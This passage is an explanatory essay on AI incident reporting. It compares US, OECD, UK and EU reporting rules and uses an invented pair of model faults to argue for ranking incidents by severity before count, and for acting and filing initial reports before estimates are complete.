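Lawmakers in both California and New York wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale" of foreseeable risks (New York State Senate). Yet California's SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. A developer could therefore complete a report in either state without saying how many people were affected.

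The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is a common format that countries can adapt. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. Reports in this format would make severity easier to compare across countries, but comparing frequency would also require counts with matching units and denominators.

Older rules for digital services focus more on scale. The UK data regulator's guidance, ICO's *Report a NIS incident*, tells providers to assess an incident's geographic reach, the extent of the disruption and the extent of the impact on users.

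Developers' published safety policies also emphasize severity, partly because of these laws. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they respond to critical safety incidents. The EU code requires a framework with tiers of systemic risk. A policy could meet both requirements without including a rule for ranking B against A.

### Counting first or severity first

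The main argument for counting is that attention tends to go to vivid stories. A photograph of one stroke patient will get more coverage than four million people's wasted seconds, and regulators respond to coverage too. Out-Law reports that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, asked telecoms companies to report incidents within 24 hours if they were likely to draw media or political interest, while others could wait a few days. An agency that expects questions from ministers has good reason to want early notice, but a team that ranked its repairs by likely coverage would neglect people whose problems attract little of it.

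The harm from mild faults also adds up, and some of their occurrences aren't mild. If one garbled reply in 200,000 scrambled a drug dose and caused a stroke or seizure, A would have caused 20 of them, as many as B. Reading a typical garbled reply wouldn't reveal this. Before the team labels A as mild, it should search the garbled replies about medicines, legal deadlines and other subjects where a wrong word can do serious damage.

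The argument for ranking by severity first is that totals and averages hide the people who are worst off. B's extra cases average out to one for every 1,630 pieces of advice, but the harm was concentrated in a small group of heavy users. If four million people each lose ten seconds, nobody is much worse off, but a stroke can leave a person unable to work or speak. Some people would say that no number of garbled replies could be as bad as one stroke.

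Investigators also usually measure severe events least accurately. A 1% error in A's count is 40,000 replies, more than all of B's estimated occurrences. B's estimated count varies threefold, and the estimated number of injuries varies sixfold. A ranking by count and weight therefore looks most precise for the fault that matters least to each person affected.

Ranking by severity first seems right for this pair, because B ranks higher under any weight above 245, even with its lowest count. Counts are more useful for comparing incidents that have met the same severity threshold, and mild faults that compete for ordinary engineering time. Regulators could similarly require reports of severe cases and accept voluntary reports of the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines the roles of mandatory and voluntary reporting in nine systems from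 other safety-critical industries.

### Acting before the estimate is finished

The team should wait for a better estimate only if some plausible result would change what it does. Withdrawing the update is justified whether B occurred 16,300 or 48,900 times, so more counting can't improve that decision. The count might matter for A, because if the 4,000,000 turned out to be 40,000, the team could reasonably leave the repair for the next scheduled release.

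Waiting also carries a risk. At full rollout, the invented update adds about 9,400 pieces of bad advice a day, which at the injury rate above means roughly six extra strokes or serious seizures for each day of delay. If the team has seen only a few complaints and thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, the expected harm from another day is still 0.6 of a stroke or serious seizure. The team has to weigh that against the inconvenience of going back to last week's model. It won't have these exact figures on day 2, but even a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten may be enough to decide.

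Acting early is easiest to justify when the team can reverse the action. Pausing a rollout has few downsides and keeps more people from being exposed. A rollback is a bigger step, since the previous version has its own faults and may lack a security fix. If the update had closed a security hole that attackers were already using, the team might do better to keep the update and block medication questions for a few days.

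Acting early shouldn't destroy evidence. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the EU AI Act bars providers from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later evaluation of the incident's causes, unless they have told the authorities first.

Developers don't have to wait for the final count to report to regulators either. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers amend theirs. In the invented incident, the first report could include the number of exposed conversations (26 million), the replies confirmed so far, and the date by which reviewers expect to have an estimate.
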